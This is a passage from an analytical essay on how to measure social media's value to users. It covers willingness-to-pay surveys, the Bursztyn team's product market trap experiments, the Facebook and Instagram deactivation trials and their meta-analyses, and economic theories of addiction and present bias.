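One explanation Sunstein considers for the gap is the endowment effect, people's tendency to value things more once they own them. For example, people demand more to sell a coffee mug than they would pay to buy it. But the effect usually only doubles the price, so users who would pay $5 for Facebook would want about $10 to stop using it, which leaves most of the $99 they demand unexplained.

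Some of the low answers are probably protests. People who have always had Facebook for free may resent a monthly fee and say $0 to show it. This would explain why willingness to pay was so low for every platform, including WhatsApp, which many people find useful every day. It also means $5 is a poor measure of how much anyone benefits from Facebook. The median for non-users was also $5, which supports this, although their average was lower than users' ($11.65 against $17.58).

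The high answers may be too high because people neglect opportunity costs. Someone who has to pay $20 a month will think about what else $20 could buy, but someone naming a price for quitting may not think about what they would do with the money, so they have less reason to keep the figure down. The high answers are also suspiciously similar across platforms. All nine had a median between $88 and $100, whereas the students in the European laboratory wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp and only €1.52 to give up LinkedIn. The two groups differ in many ways, but many of Sunstein's respondents seem to have just picked a round number near $100.

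His remaining explanation, that social media is a Wasting Time Good, could account for how little people would pay to use it. It doesn't explain why they would demand so much money to stop, because someone who thought the time worthless should be happy to stop for a few dollars. Something must also make stopping hard, such as a habit, a craving or the fact that everyone else is still there.

Sunstein concludes that both questions have severe limitations as measures of welfare. The experiments with real payments are more credible than his surveys, and they suggest the typical user would want tens of dollars a month to leave Facebook. But they measure what a user loses by leaving while everyone else stays.

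### Leaving alone and leaving together

Sunstein gives the example of a party on Saturday that many of your friends will attend. You would want to go, because your absence might suggest that you don't like your friends, or because they would grow closer without you. You could even pay a lot for a ticket, though you might like it best if the host cancelled.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested whether social media is like this. They recruited US college students in the summer of 2023 and asked them for three valuations of the same app, each covering four weeks. The main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. For comparison, another 272 students answered the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps.

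The first valuation, the standard one, asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account while everyone else kept using theirs. A series of offers narrowed each answer to a $20 range, and the researchers used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure to give students a financial reason to answer truthfully. Students had practised on a ride-sharing app, and 87% passed a test of whether they understood how asking for more would affect their chance of being paid.

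For the second valuation, students had to imagine that the researchers were also offering all the other participating students at their university money to deactivate. The researchers said they expected 90% of those students to comply. Each student again named a price for leaving the app, this time assuming that many classmates would leave too.

For the third valuation, each student first chose, with no money involved, between deactivating every participating student's account, including their own, and leaving things as they were. Students who chose the shutdown then chose again, this time with a payment offered for leaving things as they were. A student who turned down $20 and still chose the shutdown was in effect paying $20 for it. Students who wanted to keep the app said how much they would need to be paid to accept a shutdown. The researchers promised to pay the other students just enough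 to compensate them, so that nobody had to worry about making classmates worse off.

| | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone (average) | wants $55 | wants $47 | wants $49 |
| Leaving when others are asked to leave too (average) | wants $39 | wants $37 | wants $41 |
| Everyone leaves (average) | would pay $24 | would pay $6 | wants $17 |
| Users who would choose the shutdown without payment | 60% | 46% | 26% |
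| Users who say they would prefer a world without the app | 33% | 57% | 5% |

These are the published figures. Sunstein's chapter uses figures from an earlier working paper by Bursztyn and colleagues: $59 for leaving TikTok on one's own, and $28 and $10 for the two shutdowns.

The fall from $55 to $39 is a network effect, which economists have long expected because an app is more useful when more people are on it. The change from wanting $39 to paying $24 is more surprising, because other students leave in both cases. It happens because students are comparing different options. In the second valuation, classmates are leaving whatever the student decides, so the student chooses between being one of the few people still on TikTok and being off it with everyone else. In the third, the student chooses between a campus where everyone uses TikTok and one where nobody does.

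Students who didn't use the apps wanted a shutdown even more. On average they would have paid $65 to remove TikTok from their campus and $39 to remove Instagram, although the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people. Standard measures of consumer surplus count the apps' value to these students as zero, on the assumption that a product can't affect people who don't use it.

### Why a trap needs neither addiction nor error

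Bursztyn and colleagues write u(1, X) for a person's well-being when they use a product that a share X of other people also use, and u(0, X) for their well-being when they don't. For a free product, the usual consumer surplus is u(1, X) − u(0, X), which compares using the product with being the one person who stays off it. They call u(1, X) − u(0, 0) the product market surplus, which compares using the product with a world where nobody does. A user is in a product market trap when their consumer surplus is positive but their product market surplus is negative. This can happen only if u(0, X) is lower than u(0, 0), which means that other people's use makes non-users worse off.

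Together, the three TikTok valuations show how much better or worse off an average user would be than on a campus without TikTok. When everyone uses it, the student is $24 worse off. Leaving alone would make the student another $55 worse off, for a total of $79. If the others left and the student stayed, the student would be $39 better off. This last figure simplifies the second valuation by assuming that all the other students would leave.

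| An average TikTok user, over four weeks | Other students use TikTok | Other students have left |
|---|---|---|
| The student uses TikTok | −$24 | +$39 |
| The student doesn't | −$79 | $0 |

The student in the table is better off using TikTok whatever the others do, by $55 if the others stay and by $39 if they leave. So everyone uses it and ends up at −$24, although they would all be at zero if nobody did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all of them. The student could know exactly how TikTok affects them, have perfect self-control, and still use it every day.

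The cause is an externality, a harm to other people that nobody takes into account. When one more student joins, those who have stayed off miss a little more of what their friends are talking about. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes how a trap could build up. Most of the first people to join a platform really like it. As their number grows, staying off becomes more uncomfortable, until others join who would have been happier if the platform had never existed.

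As the table shows, the student's choice to use TikTok reveals that using it is better than being the only one without it, but not whether TikTok's existence is good for the student. The usual argument from revealed preference, that people wouldn't use a product unless it made them better off, therefore fails here. For the same reason, adding up $55 for every user would count the unpleasantness of being left out as a benefit of the app. A company could even increase its measured consumer surplus by making life worse for non-users, for example by hiding comments from people without an account.

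An agreement to quit would also be hard to keep. If everyone else left, the student in the table would gain $39 by going back, and about 70% of users wanted some payment to stay off even then. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students may enjoy being among the few with access to new trends. Others may like the videos but dislike dealing with people they know on the app.

The researchers also asked users who would prefer a world without the app why they still used it. Answers could fall into more than one category. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. One wrote that without the app they would be "completely out of the loop". Among the TikTok users, 33% mentioned addiction and 31% entertainment, compared with 11% and 21% of the Instagram users. So people can be trapped without being addicted, but some of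 these users report both.

Another question gives less support to this explanation. When the researchers asked the same users how they would feel if they alone deactivated, only 35% of TikTok users and 38% of Instagram users mentioned missing out. About a third said they wouldn't much mind, and almost a fifth thought it would do them good. Among Instagram users who wanted to keep the platform, 41% mentioned missing out, so the fear seems about as common among people who are glad Instagram exists.

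Traps may also occur outside social media. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, 44% of people who owned something from a luxury brand said they would prefer a world without that brand. Among iPhone owners, 91% wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. Both questions were hypothetical, and people may want fewer new iPhones for reasons other than status, such as the expense.

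### How much the experiment can support

The students were not typical of social media users. They were about 21 on average, and nearly three-quarters of the users were women. Many potential participants dropped out when they learned that they might have to deactivate their accounts, and only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Those who refused probably valued the apps more. A large minority of the Instagram users who refused, 39%, still said they would prefer a world without it, but the share was 57% among those who took part. The averages therefore don't necessarily apply to all students, let alone to retired people who use Facebook to see photographs of their grandchildren.

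The Instagram average is also less certain than the TikTok one. Some Instagram users would have paid more than $200 for a shutdown, while others wanted more than $200 to accept it. With such a wide spread and only 235 users, another sample could easily have given a slightly positive average instead of −$6. The median Instagram user wanted a small payment to accept the shutdown, while the median TikTok user would have paid a small amount for it.

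Maps provides the most useful check. Students put a positive value on navigation apps even when asked about removing them for everyone, so the wording of the question doesn't automatically produce a negative answer. But the value of Maps still fell from $49 to $17, and Bursztyn and colleagues found that 26% of its users put a negative value on it. It is hard to believe that fear of missing out keeps a quarter of users on a map app, especially when only 5% said they would prefer a world without it. The researchers suggest that some students may dislike large technology companies, or dislike seeing other people on their phones.

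If the whole $32 came from attitudes like these, and they affected the other apps equally, correcting for them would change the average TikTok valuation from −$24 to +$8 and the Instagram one from −$6 to +$26. This correction is probably too large, since part of the fall for Maps may reflect a real effect on non-users. Even after the correction, Instagram's value falls by $21 more than that of Maps when the question changes from quitting alone to a shutdown, and the difference is statistically significant. So the experiment gives good evidence that the standard measure overstates what these apps are worth to students, but weaker evidence that the average user would be better off if the apps didn't exist.

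Users' choices also seem to conflict with their stated preferences. Among TikTok users, 60% chose the shutdown, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Even those who preferred a world with TikTok would have paid $15 on average to shut it down on campus. These answers may be consistent, because a student might like four weeks off with all their friends and still want TikTok to be there afterwards. The rest of the world would also keep making videos during a campus shutdown, and students could catch up on them later. If that is why users chose the shutdown, the 60% wanted a shared break, and it would be wrong to say that they all wished TikTok did not exist.

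For Instagram the difference runs the other way, with 46% choosing the shutdown and 57% preferring a world without the app. TikTok therefore looks worse than Instagram when students put a price on a shutdown, but better when they say whether they would prefer a world without the app. For both apps, people who wanted a world without the app put a lower value on it, so the two questions measure something in common, but neither gives a reliable count of how many users are trapped.

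Students were also used to deciding whether to use an app themselves, but had little experience of deciding whether their whole university should. The researchers said that the mass deactivation would go ahead only if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university, which they never did. They admit that their approach "may come close to the boundary of deception". Students in the Instagram study put the chance of recruiting enough people at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely valued the app less, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the negative answers. But no student in the experiment spent four weeks on a campus without TikTok or Instagram, so the prices they gave depend on their guesses about what that would be like.

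## Do people feel better using social media or doing without it?

The students who put a price on a campus without TikTok were guessing what it would be like. Other researchers have paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for several weeks and then asked them how they felt. On average, those who left felt slightly better, though the evidence of improvement is stronger in how they remembered the whole period than in how they felt from moment to moment. Many still wanted a lot of money to stay off for another month.

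### Adding up moments

The most direct way to measure momentary enjoyment is experience sampling, in which a phone or beeper interrupts people several times a day and they record what they are doing and how they feel. The day reconstruction method is less disruptive but relies on memory, though only of the previous day. People divide that day into episodes, such as the drive to work or an hour of television, and say what they were doing in each one, who was with them and how they felt.

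To turn such ratings into total enjoyment over time, Kahneman and colleagues add them up, as in the example of Ruth's evening. They show that this rule follows from three assumptions:

1. Adding a stretch of neutral time to an experience doesn't change its total.
2. Improving any moment never lowers the total.
3. If two experiences both improve by the same number of points for the same length of time, whichever had the higher total still has it.

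The third assumption needs a scale with equal steps. If people can only say which of two moments felt better, Kahneman and colleagues assume instead that replacing part of an experience with a better part always improves the whole. A function must then convert the ratings before anyone can add them up.

Under this rule, the order of events doesn't matter, so an hour rated 8 followed by an hour rated 3 is worth the same as the reverse. That is reasonable only if each rating already reflects what came before. A strenuous walk feels worse after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk, and the rule accounts for this as long as the walker rates the walk as it feels at the time.

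### What memory leaves out

Most surveys ask people to look back over weeks, but people don't remember an experience by adding up its moments. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people put a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water warmed to 15°C. For the 21 people who felt a clear improvement, average pain on a scale from 0 to 14 was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 17 of them chose the longer one.

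To compare the two trials, suppose that pain stayed at 8.5 for the first minute and then fell steadily.

| | 60-second trial | 90-second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain (points × minutes) | 8.5 | 11.7 |
| Average of the worst moment and the last moment | 8.5 | 6.45 |

The longer trial includes all the pain of the shorter one and more, but it ends less painfully. Kahneman and colleagues found that the average of how an experience feels at its most intense moment and at its end predicts people's memories of it well, while its duration hardly matters. Among colonoscopy patients, later ratings of how bad the procedure was had a correlation of 0.67 with this average but only 0.03 with the procedure's length, which varied widely around a mean of 23 minutes.

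A feed could leave a similarly misleading memory. Suppose Ruth scrolls for 90 minutes and her enjoyment averages 4, one point below neutral, but it reaches 9 during a funny video and is 7 during the last one. The sum is −1.5 (one point below neutral for 1.5 hours), while the average of the peak and the end is 8. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used short episodes that were pleasant or unpleasant throughout, and the participants had nothing to do but sit through them.

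### Feelings during and after use

People can also be wrong about how a feed will make them feel. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Sagioglou and Greitemeyer in which people expected 20 minutes on Facebook to improve their mood, but those assigned to browse it for 20 minutes reported feeling worse.

Momentary reports over longer periods are less consistent. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* describes a study in which people were prompted to report their mood during a week of restricted use, with mixed results. It also cites a trial in which even four weeks without social media had no effect on daily reports of well-being or loneliness.

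These studies compare people who have access to a platform with people who have less access or none. None of them compares an hour on a feed with an hour of some other leisure activity, which we would need to judge Ruth's choice. Someone may enjoy every minute of scrolling and still have a better day without it, because of what they do instead or how well they sleep.

### Four weeks without Facebook in 2018

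Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment before the November 2018 US midterm elections. They recruited people through Facebook advertisements that didn't mention the study was about social media, and asked them for the lowest payment they would take to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks. Of the 2,743 users who reached this stage, 61% asked for less than $102. From that 61%, the researchers randomly chose 580 people to be offered $102 and another 1,081 to be offered nothing, as a comparison group. They checked profile pages about four times a day, and the paid group's accounts were inactive on 90% of checks. All but 24 people in the two groups finished the final survey.

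The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Outcome | Effect of leaving Facebook |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life over the past four weeks | +0.12 |
| Anxiety over the past four weeks | +0.10 |
| Depression over the past four weeks | +0.09 |
| Happiness over the past four weeks | +0.08 |
| Overall index of subjective well-being | +0.09 |
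| Feelings at the moment of a text message | +0.01 to +0.06, not statistically significant |
| Index of news knowledge and attention to news | −0.19 |

The clear gains were all in people's answers about the past month. The researchers also sent everyone a daily text message asking how happy or lonely they felt at that moment, or what emotion they had felt in the past ten minutes, and those answers barely differed between the groups. There was no clear difference in answers to messages that arrived at the time of day when a person normally used Facebook most, either. The text-message estimates are imprecise, and the highest is close to the figure for remembered happiness, so momentary enjoyment may still have changed. But if value consists of felt moments, the trial provides weaker evidence than its headline result suggests.

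Leaving Facebook freed up about an hour a day. People spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time on other websites and social media. They also spent eight minutes less a day following the news than the comparison group, which spent 52 minutes. On a quiz about recent events, the comparison group scored 7.26 out of 10, and leaving Facebook lowered the score by 0.14. The political views of people who left also became less polarised.

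The experiment shows why simple correlations are a poor guide to Facebook's effect on well-being. Before it began, heavier users were less happy than lighter users, and the gap implied that leaving Facebook would raise well-being by about 0.23 standard deviations, but leaving actually raised it by 0.09. Some of the correlation probably exists because unhappy people spend more time on Facebook, or because something else, such as a low income, makes people both unhappy and more likely to use it.

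### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Two of the researchers from the 2018 trial, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, helped lead two much larger trials with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, before the presidential election of November 2020. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The researchers paid 27% of participants $150 to stay off one platform for six weeks and paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the comparison covers the remaining five weeks. Some of the researchers worked at Meta, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

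| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Reduction in daily time on the platform's app | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Reduction in daily time on all phone apps | 9 minutes | about zero |
| Improvement in emotional state (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Who seemed to benefit most | people aged 35 and over | women aged 18 to 24 (0.111) |

Emotional state here combines three answers about how much of the past four weeks people had felt happy, depressed or anxious. These answers also depend on memory, but they at least concern duration. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is statistically significant on its own, but it fails the standard the researchers set in advance once they adjust for the 61 outcomes they examined. They had not planned the comparisons by age and sex, so the large effect for young women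 is a good reason for another trial but not yet an established finding.

About a quarter of participants let the researchers track their apps. In this group, people who left Instagram put all the time they saved into other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. The 0.041 is therefore the benefit of replacing Instagram with other apps. Ruth would be in the same position as these participants if she deleted her video feed and spent the evening on a different one. The trial doesn't measure how much she would gain from the walk.

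### How large is 0.06 of a standard deviation?

If people's answers follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the distribution to above 52.4% of people. In the newspaper article *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2025) equate the results of the 2020 trials to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". They also compare the results with those of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness, which improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook or Instagram was roughly a fifth as effective.

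An average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations could come from everyone feeling very slightly better, or from 6% of users improving by a full standard deviation while nobody else changed. Interviews after the 2018 trial suggest that the effects varied from person to person. One participant felt less stressed and didn't miss Facebook at all. Another, who spent a lot of time alone, reported feeling "very cut off from people that I like". The benefits were smaller for people who were already happy and had busy social lives offline.

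Small average effects can still matter when a product has billions of users. According to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report*, the Happier Lives Institute makes this point about an effect of 0.09, which many scholars would call trivial. In a chapter of Helliwell, Layard and colleagues' *World Happiness Report 2026*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch calculate that if cutting back on social media for two weeks improved young adults' well-being by 0.22 standard deviations, clinical depression would fall by about a third. Their calculation uses a well-being scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 indicates probable depression.

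On a bell curve with those figures, 7.7% of people score below 41. Moving everyone up by 0.22 standard deviations reduces that to 5.0%, which is indeed a fall of about a third. With the 2020 Facebook trial's estimate of 0.060, the share falls to 6.8%, a drop of only about a ninth. Both calculations assume that people near the threshold improve as much as everyone else. So the argument from scale is sound, but the size of the public benefit depends heavily on which estimate is right.

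### What the trials can't settle

Participants know whether they have left Facebook, so they may say what they think researchers want to hear. In 2018, Allcott and colleagues asked participants whether they thought the study had an agenda. Most (62%) thought it had none or weren't sure, and those who thought the aim was to show that Facebook is bad for people gave results similar to everyone else's. In 2020, the researchers had the comparison group deactivate for a week too, so that everyone felt part of the same kind of study. Many smaller trials tell the comparison group to carry on as usual. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* criticises that design for failing to rule out the effects of expectations, and describes a trial that gave the comparison group a different activity instead.

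According to Haidt and Rausch, documents from a lawsuit show that Meta ran its own trial in 2020, asking randomly chosen users to leave Facebook for a week. Those users reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. That objection is fair in principle, since people who have read that Facebook makes them miserable might expect to feel better without it, but it applies to almost any trial the company could have run.

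The trials also exclude the people who value the platforms most. In 2018, the 39% of users who wanted $102 or more to stay off the platform were left out of the comparison, and almost a fifth of everyone asked wanted more than $500. In 2020, participants had to accept $25 a week, and fewer than 1% of the users Meta invited completed the study. Among the 2018 participants, those who asked for more money gained about as much well-being from staying off as those who asked for less. This is mildly reassuring, but someone who wants $900 because Facebook is her only contact with her grandchildren may have little in common with someone who wants $90.

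Finally, each participant left while nearly everyone else stayed. If being the only one off a platform is unpleasant, as the work on product market traps suggests, people might gain more by leaving together. But they might gain less, because participants in both trials could still use Facebook Messenger to reach friends who had stayed. A trial of individuals can't show which effect would be larger.

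### Why the pooled estimates disagree

Researchers have asked people to give up or cut back on social media in dozens of smaller trials, with varied results. *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being* cites one in which people who went without social media became lonelier and had more negative feelings. Meta-analyses combine such results into an average effect, but these averages are disputed.

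In 2024, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average improvement of 0.088 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.018 to 0.197. Because that range includes zero, he concluded that the experiments undermine the claim that using less social media would improve mental health. His estimate is almost the same as the 0.09 from the 2018 trial, and the two results seem contradictory only because the 2018 estimate was precise enough to exclude zero.

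Ferguson's critics object to what he averaged. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, point out that he didn't examine whether the length of the break mattered. Haidt and Rausch cite a reanalysis of his data in which breaks of less than a week made people feel worse (−0.175) and longer ones made them feel better (+0.156). If people spend the first few days irritable and reaching for their phones, averaging short breaks with long ones will hide a benefit. After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* objects that Ferguson combined depression, anxiety, life satisfaction, loneliness and passing moods into a single number for each study. This loses important information, because a product can affect feelings and judgements differently.

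Later meta-analyses mostly report larger benefits from cutting back on social media. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 randomised trials with 5,544 participants. Haidt and Rausch, who took the figure in their population calculation from this study, report its results as improvements of 0.19 for depression, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.22 for well-being. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) also found a small benefit across 20 trials. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) put the effect on depressive symptoms at 0.25 across ten trials, after adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But ten studies of positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction, with 4,674 participants, show no significant average effect on any of the three. The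 evidence for a benefit is therefore stronger for symptoms of depression than for everyday enjoyment.

Trial size also matters, because small trials produce erratic results and the striking ones attract more attention. Each of the 32 trials in the analysis by Burnell and colleagues had less than a third as many participants as the 2020 Facebook trial. Allcott and colleagues compared their 2020 results with seven earlier experiments, which had a weighted average estimate of 0.11. Estimates from two of the seven, with about 150 people each, ranged from 0.02 to 0.47. But some of the small trials restricted all social media, while the large ones removed a single platform and left people free to use its rivals. The best available estimate for quitting only Facebook is 0.06 to 0.09. Giving up all social media may well have a larger effect, but the evidence for it is less reliable.

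### The dispute over adolescents

These experiments provide little evidence about children, because almost all the participants were adults. Of those that Haidt and Rausch discuss in detail, the closest to a study of children involved 220 distressed Americans aged 17 to 25. Those who cut their use to an hour a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious and slept better than those who carried on as usual. DSIT's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026*, published by the British government in July 2026, examined restrictions for 13- to 17-year-olds, including a limit of 15 minutes a day for one group. The study was qualitative, so it describes young people's experiences and doesn't estimate an average effect.

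Haidt and Rausch argue that social media is unsafe for adolescents. They also argue that it caused the rise in mental illness among young people in many Western countries in the 2010s, though they accept that this separate claim is harder to prove. Experiments are only one of their seven kinds of evidence. The others include surveys of teenagers and parents, internal company documents and studies of places that got fast internet at different times. Haidt and Rausch describe themselves as "making the case for the prosecution", and ask readers to side with the stronger evidence rather than wait for certainty, which they say would leave children exposed to harm.

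In the next chapter of the same report, *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) urge more caution. They examined three prominent reviews of social media and adolescent mental health. The reviews drew on similar kinds of research but reached different conclusions, and fewer than 1% of their sources overlapped. This shows that experts can reach opposite conclusions partly because they have read different studies, and that a long list of supporting evidence may reflect how its compilers chose it. It doesn't show that social media is harmless.

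*International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 85 of 136 countries, people under 25 are happier than people their age were in 2006–2010. But in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, young people's ratings of their lives have fallen by an average of 0.86 points out of 10. Young people use social media heavily in most of the world, so it can't by itself explain why their happiness fell in some countries and rose in others, though it might do more harm in some societies than in others.

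The amount of use seems to matter too. According to the Wellbeing Research Centre (2026), young people who use social media for less than an hour a day report higher well-being than heavier users or those who don't use it. These are correlations, and teenagers without accounts may differ from their classmates in many other ways, but the findings don't support the idea that the ideal amount for everyone is zero.

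### Why people who felt better still wanted to be paid

In the 2018 trial, about 80% of the people who left Facebook for four weeks said the break had been good for them. Yet they still wanted a substantial payment to stay off for another four weeks. Sunstein finds this puzzling, since people should not need much money to keep doing something that makes them feel better.

He puts the median price at about $86 after the break, compared with $100 before it. But the $100 was the median for everyone the researchers asked, including the 39% who wanted too much to take part. Allcott and colleagues instead asked both groups to name a price for the second four weeks, once before the first four weeks and again afterwards. The price rose in the comparison group, perhaps because Thanksgiving was approaching, and fell among those who had been off Facebook. The difference was between $14 and $18 on average,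 or about 14%, so the month changed people's valuations, but not by much.

The small size of the benefit explains part of the puzzle. Happiness rose by 0.12 on a scale from 1 to 7, and as Sunstein suggests, someone could easily fail to notice that change or fail to connect it with Facebook. This explains why people didn't volunteer to stay off without pay, but not why they wanted so much money to do it.

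Participants may have anchored on a number they had already heard. When the paid group learned that they would get $102 for the first four weeks, the price they asked for the next four jumped before they had spent any time away. Some explained that eight weeks off would be much more awkward than four, but the researchers concluded from their comments that the offer had also influenced them. Anchoring makes the exact figure unreliable, but it can't fully explain it, because people had named substantial prices before they heard any offer.

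Habit or addiction might keep the price high even when use brings little pleasure. A month after the trial, people who had left Facebook reported spending 12 fewer minutes a day on the app, a fall of 23%, which suggests that the break had weakened a habit or taught them something. Among iPhone users who copied the figure from their phone's own records, the fall was only 8% and could have been due to chance. Most people went back quickly, and nine weeks after the trial only 5% were still off Facebook, compared with 2.5% of the comparison group. The price fell by only 14% after a month of abstinence, and it would probably have fallen further if craving were the main reason it was high. The one-week study that prompted people for their mood also found that restricting social media did not make them want to use it more.

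Sunstein also suggests that people may accept being slightly less happy in order to do what their friends do or to avoid being the odd one out. The trial can't test this, because the participants' friends stayed on Facebook throughout.

His last suggestion is that Facebook provides things people care about that scales of happiness and anxiety don't measure, such as news and contact with family. The results give this some support. People who left knew less about current events, and they became more likely to agree that Facebook helps people follow the news and that people would miss it if they used it less. Some regretted not being able to post about family birthdays or take part in online groups. Yet life satisfaction among those who left rose by more than their happiness did, even though it should reflect losses that matter to them. The explanation therefore works only if people value news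 and contact in a way that doesn't show up even when they judge their lives as a whole.

The explanations have opposite implications for how to value Facebook. If people demand high payments to give it up because using it is a habit, those payments overstate how much it benefits them. If they demand them because they value the news and friendship it provides, the happiness scores leave out part of its worth. Allcott and colleagues say it isn't clear which measure should take priority.

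## Why do people use a product more than they themselves approve of?

Fear of being left out may partly explain why people return to a platform they felt better without, but people also overdo things they do alone, which nobody would notice if they stopped. Economists, psychologists and neuroscientists have looked for causes in the users themselves. In one well-known economic theory, there is no gap between use and approval to explain, because the theory assumes that users foresee their habits and choose them.

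### Choosing a habit knowingly

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) treats an addict as someone who follows a consistent plan to get as much satisfaction as possible over their lifetime. How much a person enjoys a product today depends on a stock of past use, which builds up with each use and fades over time. A person is potentially addicted when using more now leads them to use more later. If the product is harmful, a larger stock also makes any given amount less satisfying, which is a form of tolerance.

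A rational addict takes all of this into account. For him, the full price of a cigarette is the shop price plus the value he puts on the harm it will do later. If a cigarette costs 50 cents and a smoker puts the later harm at 70 cents, he smokes it only if it is worth more than $1.20 to him. The theory implies that someone who smokes this way for forty years has got what he wanted, and that governments should therefore regulate cigarettes only because of the harm smokers do to other people.

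This account makes sense of some behaviour that looks irrational. When a habit is strong, light use tends either to grow into heavy use or to dwindle to nothing, which fits the fact that few people smoke small numbers of cigarettes for long. The account also explains why people end strong addictions abruptly, since they accept a large short-term loss for a larger long-term gain. A period of stress, such as fighting in a war, can build up enough of a stock of past use to keep someone hooked after the stress has gone.

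The theory's main test concerns future prices. A smoker who ignored the future would not react to a tax that starts next year, but a rational one would cut down now to have a weaker habit when the tax arrives. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi showed in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* that earlier evidence for this was very fragile. They then found that in US states that had passed a cigarette tax increase but not yet introduced it, consumption did fall after the announcement. So smokers look ahead to some extent, but Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people were much more short-sighted about smoking. This is awkward for Becker and Murphy, who cite a fall of over a third in smoking among men aged 21 to 24 between 1964 and 1975 as evidence that the young look ahead.

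A smoker can anticipate next year's tax and still smoke more than he would like. Becker and Murphy compare people who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. They argue that people in both groups will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits sufficiently exceed the short-term costs. They reply to the objection that real addicts are often miserable by arguing that misery leads many people into addiction, and that these people would be even more miserable without the drug.

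That is a reasonable description of a smoker who has tried chewing gum, jogging and a clinic without success, but it doesn't explain why people pay to restrict their own future choices. Someone with a consistent plan expects to agree tomorrow with what they decide today, so a lock on their phone would reduce their flexibility with little benefit. Jon Elster has similarly objected that the theory conflicts with many addicts' ambivalence and their wish for more self-control.

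### Present bias

Present bias means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that arrive now, in a way one would reject when planning ahead. In the usual formula, which the economist David Laibson popularised in 1997, the value of an option today is

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

Here u₀ is what the person gets now, u₁ is what they get a day later, and so on. The factor δ represents ordinary impatience, which shrinks a benefit by the same proportion for each extra day of delay. The factor β, which is less than 1, shrinks everything that doesn't happen now.

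Suppose that using a product brings a benefit of 10 now and a harm of 14 the next day, and that β is 0.6 and δ is 1. On the day of use, the net value is 10 − 0.6 × 14 = 1.6, so the person uses it. A day earlier, the benefit and the harm are both in the future and are discounted equally, so the person would decline because the harm is larger.

Ordinary impatience, however strong, doesn't produce this reversal. The table compares the present-biased person with an impatient one who multiplies value by 0.6 for each day of delay.

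| | Benefit | Cost | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased, planning a day ahead | 6 | 8.4 | −2.4 | decline |
| Present-biased, at the time | 10 | 8.4 | +1.6 | use |
| Impatient, planning a day ahead | 6 | 5.04 | +0.96 | use |
| Impatient, at the time | 10 | 8.4 | +1.6 | use |

In Becker and Murphy's theory, people can be this impatient and still do what they planned. A present-biased person plans to abstain and then doesn't, so he might set a time limit on Monday and resent it on Tuesday.

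He also counts only 8.4 of the 14 when he decides. The other 5.6 is an internality, a harm people do to their future selves and fail to count when choosing. The word is modelled on "externality", and economists have suggested the same remedy for both. A charge of 5.6 at the moment of use would bring his total to 10 − 8.4 − 5.6 = −4, the same as if he had counted all 14. Some economists defend cigarette taxes this way.

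Calling this a bias assumes that a person's plan is right and their later departure from it is a mistake. That is plausible when the two differ only because of when the drawbacks arrive. It is less plausible when someone plans to leave a party at ten because they have forgotten how much they like parties.

### Habits and tastes that people fail to foresee

Habit formation makes present bias more harmful, because each evening of overuse increases the temptation on later evenings. People could limit the damage if they foresaw it, but they can fail to foresee it in several ways.

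People may not realise that they are present-biased. In the example, a person who understands the problem plans to abstain tomorrow but expects to give in, and so might leave the phone at work. A naive person makes the same plan, expects to keep to it, and takes no precautions. Asking people to predict what they will do might distinguish the two, but asking what they intend to do won't.

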